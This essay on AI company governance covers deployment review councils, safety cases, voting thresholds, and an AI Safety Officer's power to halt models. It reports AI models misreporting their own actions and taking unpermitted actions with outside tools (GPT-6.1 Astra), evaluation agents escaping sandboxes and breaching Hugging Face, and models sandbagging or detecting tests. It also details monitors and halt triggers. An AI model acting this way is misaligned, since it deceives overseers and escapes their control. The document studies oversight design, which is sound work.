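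The Astra case shows that much can depend on a decision made before release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August the company determined that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. It then required monitoring whenever anyone used Astra with tools, not only in training runs and tests. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, 25 days after the first finding. A council with authority only over releases would have had nothing to decide during that period.

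Companies' own rules leave gaps in both development and deployment. Of the twelve policies that METR compared in March 2025, those of Amazon and Naver set conditions for halting deployment but none for halting development. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers models in external use, but it covers internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around the company's oversight. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines OpenAI published in September 2026 apply to reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, but not to internal or external deployment.

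A company with several such documents could still have no rule for a particular stage, because each document was written as if another covered it. A single list of triggers in the council's charter makes such gaps easier to see.

### The evidence file

The coding team's request goes to the council with a file of evidence. The first part gives the evaluation results, the version of the model used in each test, and how hard the testers tried. OpenAI uses automated tests and decides in advance which scores indicate that a model may have reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group can then ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by outside experts to draw out the ability. OpenAI treats any one-time result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because users may later find better ways to use the same model.

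A model might also do worse in a test than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's framework allows either testing in a way that overcomes the problem or assuming a cautious upper limit for the model's real ability. The 2026 guidelines add that developers should track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and should set levels at which this recognition blocks further progress.

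The council next reviews the tests of safeguards. Under the 2025 framework, staff choose how to measure how well each safeguard works and set a score it has to reach. The council can then see, for instance, that the filter against hacking requests met its target but that nobody has measured how quickly the company bans people who get past it.

The file should also include outside findings, preferably in full, since a council has no reason to accept versions with confidential information removed. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether training encouraged models to work covertly against their developers and whether anyone could detect such plans in the models' reasoning. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its published reports,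 but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

The last part should be the team's own list of open questions. For the coding agent, the list might include how the model behaves in tasks that last several days, because no test ran longer than one day. The list should also state which answers would change the team's recommendation.

### Safety cases

The file also needs a safety case to explain what the test results mean. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used them long before AI companies did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to both development and deployment, and counted training, fine-tuning and adding safeguards as development.

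A safety case divides one main claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence. The coding team might claim that staff can use the agent without an unacceptable risk of it breaking into other organisations' computers. It could support this by claiming that the agent cannot leave its sandbox (the sealed-off environment in which it works), that monitors would catch an attempt, and that the agent rarely tries. A reader can then challenge each claim separately. The case also depends on context, so a good case for an agent without internet access does not support giving it access.

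Suppose testers give the agent 300 chances to escape from the sandbox and it never succeeds. If it escaped 1% of the time, the chance of 300 failures would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The council can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. But if the engineers give the agent 10,000 tasks a week, even a rate of 0.1% would mean ten escapes a week. The testers would need about 300,000 attempts without an escape to show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000.

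The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves at work as it does in tests. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he left the company, has warned that the latest models may recognise an alignment test and behave differently outside it (Engadget, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). More tests of the same kind would not fix that, so the team would have to rely more on the sandbox and the monitors, which is a reason to make separate claims about each.

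Some researchers doubt that the method transfers to AI at all. Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that safety engineers first draw a boundary around the system, then specify the conditions in which they claim it is safe. They usually consider intended use, not deliberate attack. Long argues that anyone who tries this with a highly capable AI system immediately meets unsolved scientific problems, which theorists study under the name agent foundations. The coding agent already raises one such problem. If it writes a program that runs on another company's computer, it is not obvious whether the program is inside the boundary.

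OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. By November, OpenAI counted safety cases among the processes it had introduced. A council should probably treat a safety case as the team's best argument, which may still be wrong, and pay someone to look for mistakes in it.

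The September guidelines require a colleague to write a dissent report on each safety case, according to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The colleague looks for holes in the argument and independently estimates the risk, and the training team has to reply. Writing an assigned report takes less courage than volunteering an objection, but an assigned critic may make only a token effort, particularly if they hope to join the training team later.

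### Deadlines

Robinson complained more broadly that OpenAI moved from one launch to the next without enough care. A council can do the same if it receives the file on Thursday for a Monday launch.

Deadlines can make this better or worse, depending on who has to meet them. The FDA works to target dates for its decisions on new drugs. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs the agency approved in the last two months before a target date were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data. Even so, a reviewer who must decide by a fixed date has a reason to stop asking questions as it approaches.

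A charter can instead set a minimum period before the council votes, such as ten working days after the officer certifies that the file is complete. In the coding agent's case, the dissent report could be due on day four and the team's reply on day seven. If testers find a new hole in the sandbox on day eight, the team repairs it, repeats the test, and the ten days start again. Any member should be able to extend the period once, by perhaps five days, by naming the question that needs an answer.

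The review should also have a maximum length, such as 30 days from the date the file is complete, so that the team isn't left waiting indefinitely. By that deadline, the council must decide or state in writing exactly what evidence it still needs. Changes that only reduce risk, such as closing a security hole or withdrawing a tool, should not have to wait for the review.

### Outcomes, and what happens if the council does not act

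The council can approve the request, approve it with conditions, delay it or refuse it. An approval should name the model version, its tools and its users. For the coding agent, the council might approve use by 50 engineers for 60 days, with access to a fixed list of websites and a human check on every change to the company's security software. Someone has to be responsible for each condition, and the approval should lapse if the company breaks one.

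When the council delays a proposal, it should make a specific request, such as another week of sandbox tests by people who did not build the sandbox. If it refuses, the team can return with a different proposal. Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group should strive to make its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk. This is sensible when two options are equally safe, but it could also encourage the group to look for conditions for approval when it should refuse.

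OpenAI withheld a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026. *The Wall Street Journal*, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

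OpenAI hoped to train future models from the same base model. A council that refuses a release therefore has to specify whether it is also refusing use by staff and further training. A model can also influence other models if the company trains them on the model's output or uses it to grade their answers. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, OpenAI's guidelines recommend that developers be able to trace all such uses of a misaligned model so that they can undo the effects if necessary.

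A council may fail to decide because it lacks a quorum, splits evenly or misses its deadline, so the charter has to specify whether the proposal then goes ahead or stays blocked. American drug regulation uses both defaults. A company may generally begin a small, supervised trial of a new drug in people 30 days after it applies to the FDA, unless the agency objects. But it may not sell the drug to the public until the agency approves it, however long that takes.

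An AI company could make a similar distinction. If the council fails to act on a proposal to expand the coding agent's access, that access should stay as it is. If the council fails to act on a safeguard that has stopped working, the company should return to the last arrangement the council approved, because leaving things as they are would be dangerous. OpenAI's guidelines set a similar default for training, where a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within the time limit.

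### How many objections should stop a release

Suppose a council of five members is deciding whether to release the coding model to customers. Each member independently objects to an unsafe release with probability 0.7 and to a safe one with probability 0.1. An unsafe release here is one that every member would want to stop if they knew all the facts.

If one objection is enough to stop the release, an unsafe one gets through only when all five members miss the problem. The chance of that is 0.3^5, or 0.24%, so the council stops 99.8% of unsafe releases. But it lets a safe release through only if nobody raises a mistaken objection, which has a probability of 0.9^5, or 59%. It therefore stops 41% of safe ones. For rules that require more objections, the chance that exactly *j* of five members object is

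C(5, *j*) × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(5 − *j*)

where *p* is each member's chance of objecting and C(5, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* members from five. Adding up the chances for every *j* that meets the rule gives the middle columns of the table.

| Objections needed | Unsafe releases stopped, independent members | Safe releases stopped, independent members | Unsafe releases stopped, shared error | Safe releases stopped, shared error |
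|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99.8% | 41% | 70% | 10% |
| Two | 96.9% | 8.1% | 70% | 10% |
| Three | 83.7% | 0.9% | 70% | 10% |

The best rule depends on how common unsafe releases are and how much worse it is to let one through than to stop a safe one. If 10 of every 100 proposed releases are unsafe, lowering the number of objections needed to block a release from three to two stops about 1.3 more unsafe releases and 6.6 more safe ones. That is about five safe releases stopped for each unsafe one, which is worthwhile if the harm could be severe. Lowering the number from two to one stops only 0.28 more unsafe releases but 29.5 more safe ones, or about 104 safe releases for each unsafe one. A single veto therefore makes sense for the most serious risks, such as help with biological weapons, but is hard to justify for routine updates.

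The last two columns show what happens if all five members rely on the same briefing and make the same mistake. Either they all object or none of them does, so under every rule the council does no better than one person, stopping 70% of unsafe releases and 10% of safe ones.

Real councils are probably somewhere in between. If the members all follow the briefing half the time and judge independently the other half, a two-objection rule stops about 83% of unsafe releases. Switching to a single veto raises this only to 85%, but increases the share of safe releases stopped from 9% to 25%. With the two-objection rule and fully independent members, the council would stop 97% of unsafe releases. A council that wants to catch more unsafe models should look first at where its members get their information.

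A company can ask council members to read different parts of the raw evidence and to send the officer their written views before they discuss the matter. It can also choose members who would notice different problems, because five machine learning specialists may all miss the same point about how criminals would use the model.

OpenAI has adopted the single veto for frontier training runs. According to 卜, a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist review the safety case, and any one of them can stop the run. This power is stronger than the one the Safety Advisory Group has over releases. With the same probabilities as before, three independent reviewers would stop 97% of unsafe runs and 27% of safe ones. But two of the three lead research, so they may share assumptions and an interest in seeing the run finish.

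### Burden of proof, dissent and conflicts

The figures of 0.7 and 0.1 depend on what the chair asks the members. Members will object more often if asked "Has the team shown that the remaining risk is acceptable?" than if asked "Has anyone shown that the release is dangerous?" Thiokol's engineers in effect had to answer the second question before the Challenger launch. Suppose that question lowers a member's chance of objecting to 0.5 for an unsafe release and 0.03 for a safe one. A two-objection rule then stops 81% of unsafe releases instead of 97%, about the same drop as requiring a third objection would cause.

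A team that asks the council for something new should bear the burden of proof. An employee who reports that an approved safeguard has failed should need only reasonable grounds, and the team must then show that the safeguard still works.

Members who object, and members who approve over an objection, should put their reasons in writing. For the coding agent, the record might show that one member opposed internet access because the tests had covered only short tasks. If the agent later misbehaves on a long task, the company can see that it was warned and why the other members discounted the warning. If nothing goes wrong for a year, the council can use the record to check whether that member tends to object too often.

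Conflicts of interest also change how often the council blocks a release. When all five members attend, requiring two objections to block a release is the same as requiring four votes in favour to approve it, but the two rules differ when members withdraw. If one member withdraws and the rule requires two objections, the council stops 92% of unsafe releases instead of 97%. If two withdraw, it stops 78%. If the charter instead requires four votes in favour and one member withdraws, a single objection blocks the release, and the council stops 34% of safe releases. Filling the empty seats with alternates who have read the file avoids both problems.

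### Appeal and override

If the coding team thinks the council has made a mistake, its appeal should go to people who are further from the launch than the council is, such as a board committee. The refusal should stay in force until they decide. Limiting appeals to new evidence or a breach of procedure helps prevent the team from presenting the same file to a more sympathetic audience.

An override is different because it does not require the council to have made an error. Someone with more authority accepts a risk that the council would not accept, as OpenAI's chief executive can with releases. This power is useful because it allows quick action in an emergency and because all five council members can be wrong.

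A charter can discourage overrides without banning them. It could require the executive to sign a statement of the risk and the reasons for accepting it, and to send this to the directors within 24 hours. American nuclear plants once had the same limit for a similar disagreement. The override could then take effect only after several days, so that the directors have time to reverse it. The delay matters most when nobody can undo the decision, as when a company releases model weights, which it can't recall once strangers have downloaded them. It matters less for the coding agent, which the company can withdraw from its engineers in an afternoon.

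The charter could reserve overrides for the full board when the risks are most serious. The chief executive would then have to persuade a majority of directors, who would share responsibility for the outcome.

### The cost of delay

A council that can refuse a deployment will sometimes refuse wrongly, and delay can also do harm. For example, a model that finds software flaws also helps the people who repair them, so each month without it leaves open flaws that criminals might discover. A careful company may also lose customers to a less careful one. The world would then get much the same capability with weaker safeguards, and the careful company would have less money and influence.

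In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that stricter security for research had brought great cost and delays, and that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI also said that its September halt to the training and evaluation of its most capable models lasted 11 days. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that in November the company cited the halt's harm to its competitive position as a reason for common standards. OpenAI has an interest in emphasising the burdens of its precautions, but the precautions undoubtedly imposed some.

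Time limits address much of the first complaint. If a mistaken objection can hold up a safe release for no more than 30 days, the two-objection rule in the example delays a safe release by 2.4 days on average, and the single veto delays it by 12.3. The two weeks of reading time add more delay than two-objection vetoes do, but teams can use much of that period to finish other work. The council must still give a reasoned decision by the deadline, because if approval were automatic on day 30, a team could get it by answering questions slowly.

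Staged release, such as OpenAI's limited release of GPT-6 Cyber, gets a useful model to the people who need it most while the council is still learning about it. Conditional approval works similarly inside the company, as when 50 engineers use the coding agent for 60 days before other departments get it. Both methods also produce evidence that laboratory tests cannot. They depend on the company's ability to monitor use and withdraw the model, so they are of little help when the company plans to publish the model's weights.

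The complaint about rivals is harder to answer because a charter binds only the company that adopts it. The 2025 revision of OpenAI's framework includes a clause on adjusting safeguards after a rival's release. Fortune (2025) reported that the revision split safety experts, although several praised OpenAI for publishing it at all.

Common standards would be a better answer if companies kept to them. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building systems that exceed agreed levels of capability. The first level would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. TechCrunch reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that these scores are hard to compare between companies.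 OpenAI did not specify who would enforce the limits.

When one company slows down, its rivals sometimes slow down too. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, and said the decision was independent of any safety incidents. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra left Anthropic in a strong position, and concluded that Anthropic could therefore hold back its own next large models.

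A council should be wary when a product team makes the argument, because some competitor is always about to release something. OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards only after it has rigorously confirmed what the rival did. The coding team could face the same requirement. It would then have to name the rival's model and show that the model was available, was as dangerous as the team's own, and had weaker safeguards.

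## The AI Safety Officer: appointment, duties, protection and power to stop

Once the council has approved the coding agent for 50 engineers and 60 days, the AI Safety Officer has to notice if a 51st engineer gets access or if the agent is still running on day 61. The officer has this job because the council may not meet again for weeks.

### The officer's duties

The officer keeps a risk register, a running list of the ways the company's models could cause serious harm. Each entry lists the safeguards and the person responsible for them. One entry might record that the coding agent could leave its sandbox through the server it downloads software from, that a filter covers this route, and that the head of infrastructure last tested the filter in March. If it is now October, the officer should ask for another test.

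The officer also commissions evaluations, choosing the questions and the testers and paying for the work, so that the team that built the agent doesn't pick its own testers. Once the results are in, the officer certifies that the evidence file is complete. The officer should not certify that the model is safe, because council members might defer to that judgement, and the company would then be relying on one person's judgement instead of five.

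After the council approves a request, the officer tracks whether the team meets the conditions. This is hard when a condition is as vague as "monitor closely", so the officer should see the wording before the council votes. A requirement to review every flagged session within 24 hours is easier to track, because anyone with the logs can check it.

Employees need to be able to bring concerns to the officer, and to someone else if the concern is about the officer. At Anthropic, staff can report a suspected breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the report concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

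The officer leads the response when a model does something dangerous. The officer also reports to the board at fixed intervals on unmet conditions, near misses, overrides, and requests for staff or money that management turned down. Directors need to know about the refused requests to tell whether an officer overlooked a risk or lacked the staff to examine it.

### Neighbouring jobs

Several other executives have a claim to parts of this work. The table shows what each executive would do if the coding agent downloaded a program from a website that isn't on its approved list.

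| Executive | Response | Difference from the officer's job |
|---|---|---|
| Chief information security officer | Closes the route and checks for an outside intruder | Runs some of the safeguards that the officer has to question |
| Chief risk officer | Estimates the cost in lawsuits and lost customers | Looks mainly at harm to the company, not to the public |
| General counsel | Works out which authorities the company must tell | Defends the company's legal position |
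| Head of safety research | Studies why the agent did it and how to train it not to | Needs the models to keep running for research |
| AI Safety Officer | Decides whether the agent must stop, and tells the council | – |

A small company may have to combine some of these posts. The chief risk officer is probably the least awkward choice to serve as AI Safety Officer, since that job already involves overseeing other people's risks, though a risk officer from finance would need technical staff. The general counsel is a worse choice, because a lawyer preparing for a lawsuit may want fewer frank documents, while the safety officer needs people to write their doubts down. A head of safety research who was also the safety officer would often have to judge safeguards that their own team designed.

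METR's example framework divides responsibility for risk among oversight, ownership, support and assurance, much like the three lines model with the board added. The executive whose engineers use the coding agent would own its risk, and has to stay responsible for that risk even though the officer knows more about it.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

As Williams and Freund note, Anthropic promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer when it published the first version of its policy in 2023. It expanded the post's duties the following year. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, lists six duties. The officer proposes changes to the policy, approves relevant development and deployment decisions, checks major contracts against the policy, oversees its implementation and the resources for it, handles reports of non-compliance, and decides how to interpret the text.

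The duty to check contracts is easy to overlook. If a sales team promises a customer a new model by June, or weaker filters, it has made a safety decision before any reviewer has seen the evidence.

The officer shares the biggest decisions with the chief executive. Anthropic's experts draft a Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans can go ahead. They send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

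The policy has no rule for a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive. The officer has a veto if both must approve, but can only advise if the chief executive can instruct the officer to sign. Mowshowitz, blogging as thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, read version 3.0 as giving "veto points" on big advances in capability to the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and the Trust. He also considered the policy a plan that Anthropic could change at any time, in which case any veto would last only as long as the company wanted to keep it.

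The board and the Trust must also approve a Risk Report if marginal risk plays "a major role" in the case for going ahead, but the policy doesn't specify who decides whether the role is major. That decision probably falls to the chief executive and the officer, who would otherwise approve the report without the board or the Trust.

The officer has one clear power to act without the chief executive, which is to trigger a full external review. Anthropic must obtain this review if a Risk Report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits information an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. Any one of the officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can determine that the omissions are that serious.

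Risk Reports come out every three to six months, so many decisions are made between reports. Each report must cover internal deployments of the riskiest models since the last one and discuss whether the decisions to deploy them still seem reasonable. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also has a section on the review before internal deployment. These are useful checks on an officer's judgement, but the policy sets out no procedure for the officer to halt a model that is already running.

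In October 2024 Anthropic announced that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, would take over the post from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder. That appears to be its latest announcement on the subject, so Kaplan probably still holds it, though a company that relies on a named officer could easily list the current officer on a public page.

One advantage of giving the job to a founder is that colleagues listen to founders, and a chief executive would find it hard to dismiss one quietly. But Kaplan presumably owns a large stake in Anthropic, and he is one of the seven founders who control most of the votes on general matters. Anthropic won't accept an external reviewer who has a financial interest in the company. Its policy has no such rule for the Responsible Scaling Officer, and it doesn't cover who appoints or removes the officer or how the company sets the officer's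 pay.

### OpenAI's head of preparedness and posts elsewhere

In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness at a base salary of up to $555,000 (Tang, *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*, 2026). The job was to lead the technical strategy and execution of the Preparedness Framework (Capacity, *Sam Altman creates OpenAI's 'head of preparedness' role to tackle AI risks*, 2026).

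Sam Altman gave the post to Dylan Scandinaro in February 2026. Scandinaro had been on Anthropic's technical staff since May 2025 and was previously a product manager at Google DeepMind. Mint's *'Things to move fast'* (2026) reported that Altman wrote he would work "very closely" with Scandinaro on changes across the whole company. An officer with such access can get things done quickly, but the access depends on the chief executive's goodwill, and Altman seems to have chosen Scandinaro himself.

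It is hard to identify any decision the head of preparedness can make alone. The chief executive decides on releases. The September 2026 guidelines let the "head of safety" stop a frontier training run, but that title may not refer to the head of preparedness. OpenAI also had a head of safety systems, who announced his departure in July 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors the company's restructuring agreements.

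OpenAI's head of preparedness has changed several times. The company set up the preparedness team in 2023 under Aleksander Madry, then moved him to work on AI reasoning. A later head, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post to become an intern on one of OpenAI's healthcare teams. The newsletter Obsolete reported that he announced the move weeks after making it. An officer who expects to need another job in the same company has a reason not to offend the executives who would provide it, though neither man's departure is evidence of retaliation.

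When Constantin reported on the team's supposed break-up, OpenAI maintained that the team still existed. If it survived, Scandinaro probably still leads it. OpenAI's denial does not show how many people the team has or whether its head still controls their work. Both matter more to an officer than the title.

Equivalents at other companies are harder to find. Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft leave the main decisions to councils or groups of executives, and xAI divides responsibility among its "risk owners". Any of these companies may employ someone who does most of the officer's work. But an xAI employee who wanted to stop a dangerous test would have to work out which risk the test involved before knowing whom to call.

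### Reporting to the chief executive, the board or both

An officer who reports only to the chief executive hears about planned launches months in advance, and the chief executive soon steps in if a manager ignores the officer's request for test data. But when the officer objects to a launch the chief executive wants, any warning to the directors has to go through the chief executive.

Reporting only to the board committee removes that filter but creates other problems. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee consists of part-time directors, and finds no public evidence that it has dedicated staff. An officer who answers only to such a committee might go weeks without speaking to a superior. Engineers might also treat the officer as an inspector and become careful about what they mention.

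A dual reporting line, to the chief executive and the committee, is better, provided each controls different things. The chief executive can direct the officer's daily work and settle disputes over access to data and people. The committee should control anything the chief executive could use to punish the officer, including dismissal, pay and budget. Large US banks already use dual reporting lines for their chief risk officers. If the chief executive and the committee give conflicting instructions on a safety matter, the committee's should prevail. Otherwise the officer will tend to follow whichever superior is on site.

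The officer should also have time alone with the committee at every regular meeting, even when there is nothing to discuss. If private sessions take place only on request, asking for one amounts to an accusation, and the chief executive will want to know what it was about.

#### Appointment and removal

The committee should appoint the officer, but the chief executive should be able to suggest candidates and object to them. An officer whom the chief executive strongly dislikes will get very little cooperation, even with legal independence.

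Only the committee or the full board should be able to remove the officer. Before doing so, it should hear from the officer without management present and record its reasons. Incompetence, misconduct and a conflict of interest are good reasons, but a good-faith halt that turned out to be unnecessary should not be grounds for removal.

The history of OpenAI's preparedness team suggests some less obvious protections. A company can get rid of an officer without dismissing anyone, by offering the officer a more attractive job, moving the officer's staff to other departments or merging the post with another. The charter should therefore require the committee's consent before the company transfers the officer, reorganises the officer's team or makes a large cut to its budget. It should also require a private exit interview with the committee, because an officer who leaves voluntarily may have reasons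 they left out of the resignation letter.

The charter also needs a rule for vacancies. If launches continue as usual while the post is empty, the company can save a salary and avoid arguments by recruiting slowly. A deputy with full powers could serve for up to 60 days, the annual limit for a hospital's temporary radiation safety officer. After that, the council could stop accepting requests for its highest-risk decisions until the committee has appointed someone, which would give managers planning a launch a reason to want the post filled.

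#### Budget and pay

The officer needs a budget that the product departments cannot cut. The officer also needs computing power to evaluate frontier models. All of it may be in use before a launch, so the committee could reserve a share for the officer. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the "allocation of sufficient resources" to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, but the policy doesn't give the officer a budget.

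The officer's pay should not depend on launch dates, revenue, or the number of approvals or refusals. Rewarding refusals would encourage the officer to invent objections. The company can instead pay a salary and a bonus based on the committee's judgment of the quality of the officer's work.

OpenAI offered equity on top of salary for its head of preparedness, and good candidates could get equity elsewhere. But equity ties the officer's wealth to the share price and makes dismissal more costly for the officer. If an officer receives $4 million in shares that vest in equal parts over four years, dismissal after one year would cost the officer the remaining $3 million, more than five times the base salary OpenAI advertised. The company could pay the equivalent in cash instead. If it insists on shares, they should vest on schedule even if the company removes the officer, except for misconduct.

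### Stopping a model step by step

Suppose an alarm at 2 a.m. on a Saturday shows the coding agent sending data to an unknown computer outside the company. The engineers who know the agent best are asleep, and the council next meets in nine days.

The charter should list triggers, which are events that require an immediate halt. For the coding agent, they could include unapproved contact with an outside system, an escape from the sandbox, a failure of the monitoring software and any attempt to copy the model's weights. The officer should also be able to order a halt on reasonable suspicion, because no list will be complete.

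With a fixed trigger, the person on duty does not have to decide whether a strange event is serious enough to stop a test. OpenAI's responders faced that question on 27 June 2026, when they connected suspicious agent activity with the evaluation that later led to the Hugging Face breach. They advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". Under a rule that any unexplained contact between supposedly isolated agents stops the test, the decision would not have depended on how serious they thought the activity was.

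Most halts will probably be unnecessary, even if the officer's judgement is excellent. Suppose a halt costs $2 million in idle computers and lost work, and prevents $200 million in damage if the danger is real. The officer should then stop the agent whenever the chance of real danger exceeds 1%. Of 100 halts ordered at that threshold, about 99 would be false alarms. A company that judges its officer by the share of halts that proved necessary will teach the officer to wait too long.

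The halt has to work without help from the team that runs the agent. The officer, or a deputy on duty, should be able to cut the agent's network access, cancel its passwords and prevent new copies from starting. If several copies share the same infrastructure, the halt should cover all of them, since the one that set off the alarm may not be the only one misbehaving. A training run can save its progress and resume later, but a model that customers depend on may need a different response, such as a return to the previous version.

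Someone with the authority to order a stop must be available at all times. A week has 168 hours, so covering one post around the clock takes more than four people working 40 hours each, and at least five once they take holidays. The officer therefore needs deputies with the same stop authority. The deputies need regular drills, because one who has never used the control may hesitate or may find that the password has changed.

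Next, before anyone repairs or restarts a machine, the response team should copy its memory, the agent's messages, the access records and the exact version of the model, because repairs can destroy evidence of what happened. At OpenAI, agents crashed an internal service they had been using to exchange messages, and the company wiped the messages when it rebuilt the service. If preserving evidence would leave the agent connected, the agent should be halted first.

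The officer then notifies the council, perhaps within two hours. The notice should give the time of the alarm, what the officer stopped and what nobody knows yet. It doesn't have to suggest a cause, because waiting for one would delay the notice. Legal deadlines for telling the authorities are separate.

The council should vote within 72 hours on whether to ratify the halt. A smaller quorum, such as three of the five members on a call, is reasonable because the decision keeps things as they are. The members can confirm, narrow or end the halt, and should judge it by what the officer knew at the time. If the council fails to meet, the halt stays in force and the matter passes to the board committee. This prevents the officer or an absent council from keeping the agent switched off indefinitely without being held accountable.

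Only the council should be able to approve a restart after a halt. If the officer had that power, a vice president with an important deadline might keep pressing until the officer gave in or made an enemy. There is little point in pressing an officer who cannot end the halt. The rule also protects against an officer who prolongs a halt to avoid admitting a mistake.

A restart needs a new approval, so the team should show what went wrong and have someone else test the repair. Two objections would block a restart, just as they would block a release. After the crash on 4 July, OpenAI patched the server and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The agents then found another way out. A separate decision-maker might have made the same mistake, but would at least have had to ask why the agents were communicating.

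This procedure is too slow for an obvious false alarm, such as one caused by a faulty sensor. One council member could be on call to end such halts within an hour or two, after seeing the officer's evidence. Otherwise each false alarm might lead to a three-day halt, and deputies would soon become reluctant to stop anything.

### How much an hour is worth

The breach of Hugging Face gives some idea of the damage that delay can do. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI's agents took over 17,000 individual actions during an attack that lasted a weekend. If the weekend lasted roughly 60 hours, the agents averaged about 280 actions an hour.

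At a constant rate, the number of actions before the agents stop is

*N* = *r* × (*d* + *h*)

where *r* is the number of actions per hour, *d* is the time until someone detects the attack, and *h* is the time from detection to the halt. The table applies the formula to several delays.

| Time to detection | Time from detection to halt | Actions before the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 1 hour | 280 |
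| Immediate | 24 hours | 6,800 |
| 12 hours | 1 hour | 3,700 |
| 36 hours | 1 hour | 10,500 |
| 7 days | 1 hour | All 17,000 |

If detection is immediate, an officer who can act alone within an hour prevents about 98% of the actions, while a council that needs a day to assemble prevents 60%. This difference is a strong argument for letting one person order a halt and ask the council afterwards.

The last row is closest to what happened. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. By then the weekend was over, so even an instant halt would have prevented none of those 17,000 actions. Authority to stop agents is of little use unless monitoring alerts someone while they are still working. Blocking measures, such as a sandbox that refuses an unapproved connection, are better because they don't require anyone to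 react.

The true rate was also uneven, which could change the middle figures a great deal. If the agents spent 48 hours exploring and took 80% of their actions in the last 12, they would have taken only 1,700 actions before a halt at 24 hours. If they took 80% in the first 12 hours, they would have taken about 14,450 before the same halt. The number of actions is also a poor measure of harm, because thousands of them may be failed attempts, while a single one can copy a password that opens every other system.

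### Scapegoats, excuses and capture

*Sam Altman is hiring someone to worry about the dangers of AI*, O'Brien's article about OpenAI's advertisement for a head of preparedness, carried a joking photo caption, "ISO corporate scapegoat" ("ISO" means "in search of"). A company could indeed hire a well-paid officer, refuse the officer's requests, and dismiss the officer after an accident to show that it has dealt with the problem. The wide remit makes this easier. The article listed mental health, cybersecurity and runaway AI among the new head's concerns, and hardly anyone could be an expert in all three.

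The best protection is to make the officer responsible only for what the officer controls. If the officer asks for ten evaluators and management provides four, the committee's minutes should record the request, the refusal and who refused. If the chief executive overrides a halt, the chief executive should sign a statement accepting the risk. After a serious incident, someone other than the officer should investigate, and the company should pay for a lawyer who represents only the officer. A company could still blame its officer unfairly, but the officer would have documents to use in response.

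Having an officer may also make everyone else less careful. An engineer who sees odd network traffic on Saturday may assume that the officer's monitors have already flagged it. The product head may decide that safety is the officer's job and concentrate on the deadline. The officer's certificate should therefore cover only the completeness of the evidence, and the executive who wants the release should sign the claim that the remaining risk is acceptable. Every employee should also keep the right to stop work in an emergency. Deepwater Horizon's crew had that right and didn't use it, so the company also needs the officer and triggers for stopping that people can recognise.

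Capture is harder to prevent because it can happen without anyone behaving badly. An officer who spends years with the same executives, and hears every week that a rival is about to launch, may come to share their view of what is reasonable. In February 2026 Kaplan defended Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause. He told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

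The person in charge of enforcing the policy publicly defended the removal of its strictest promise. He may have been right about the competition, and an officer who never accepted a change to the rules would be useless in a field that moves this fast. But under version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer also propose all changes to the policy. The board approves them after consulting the Trust, and no one has the job of arguing against a change that loosens the rules. Anthropic could assign that job to an auditor or an outside expert, who would write to the directors separately.

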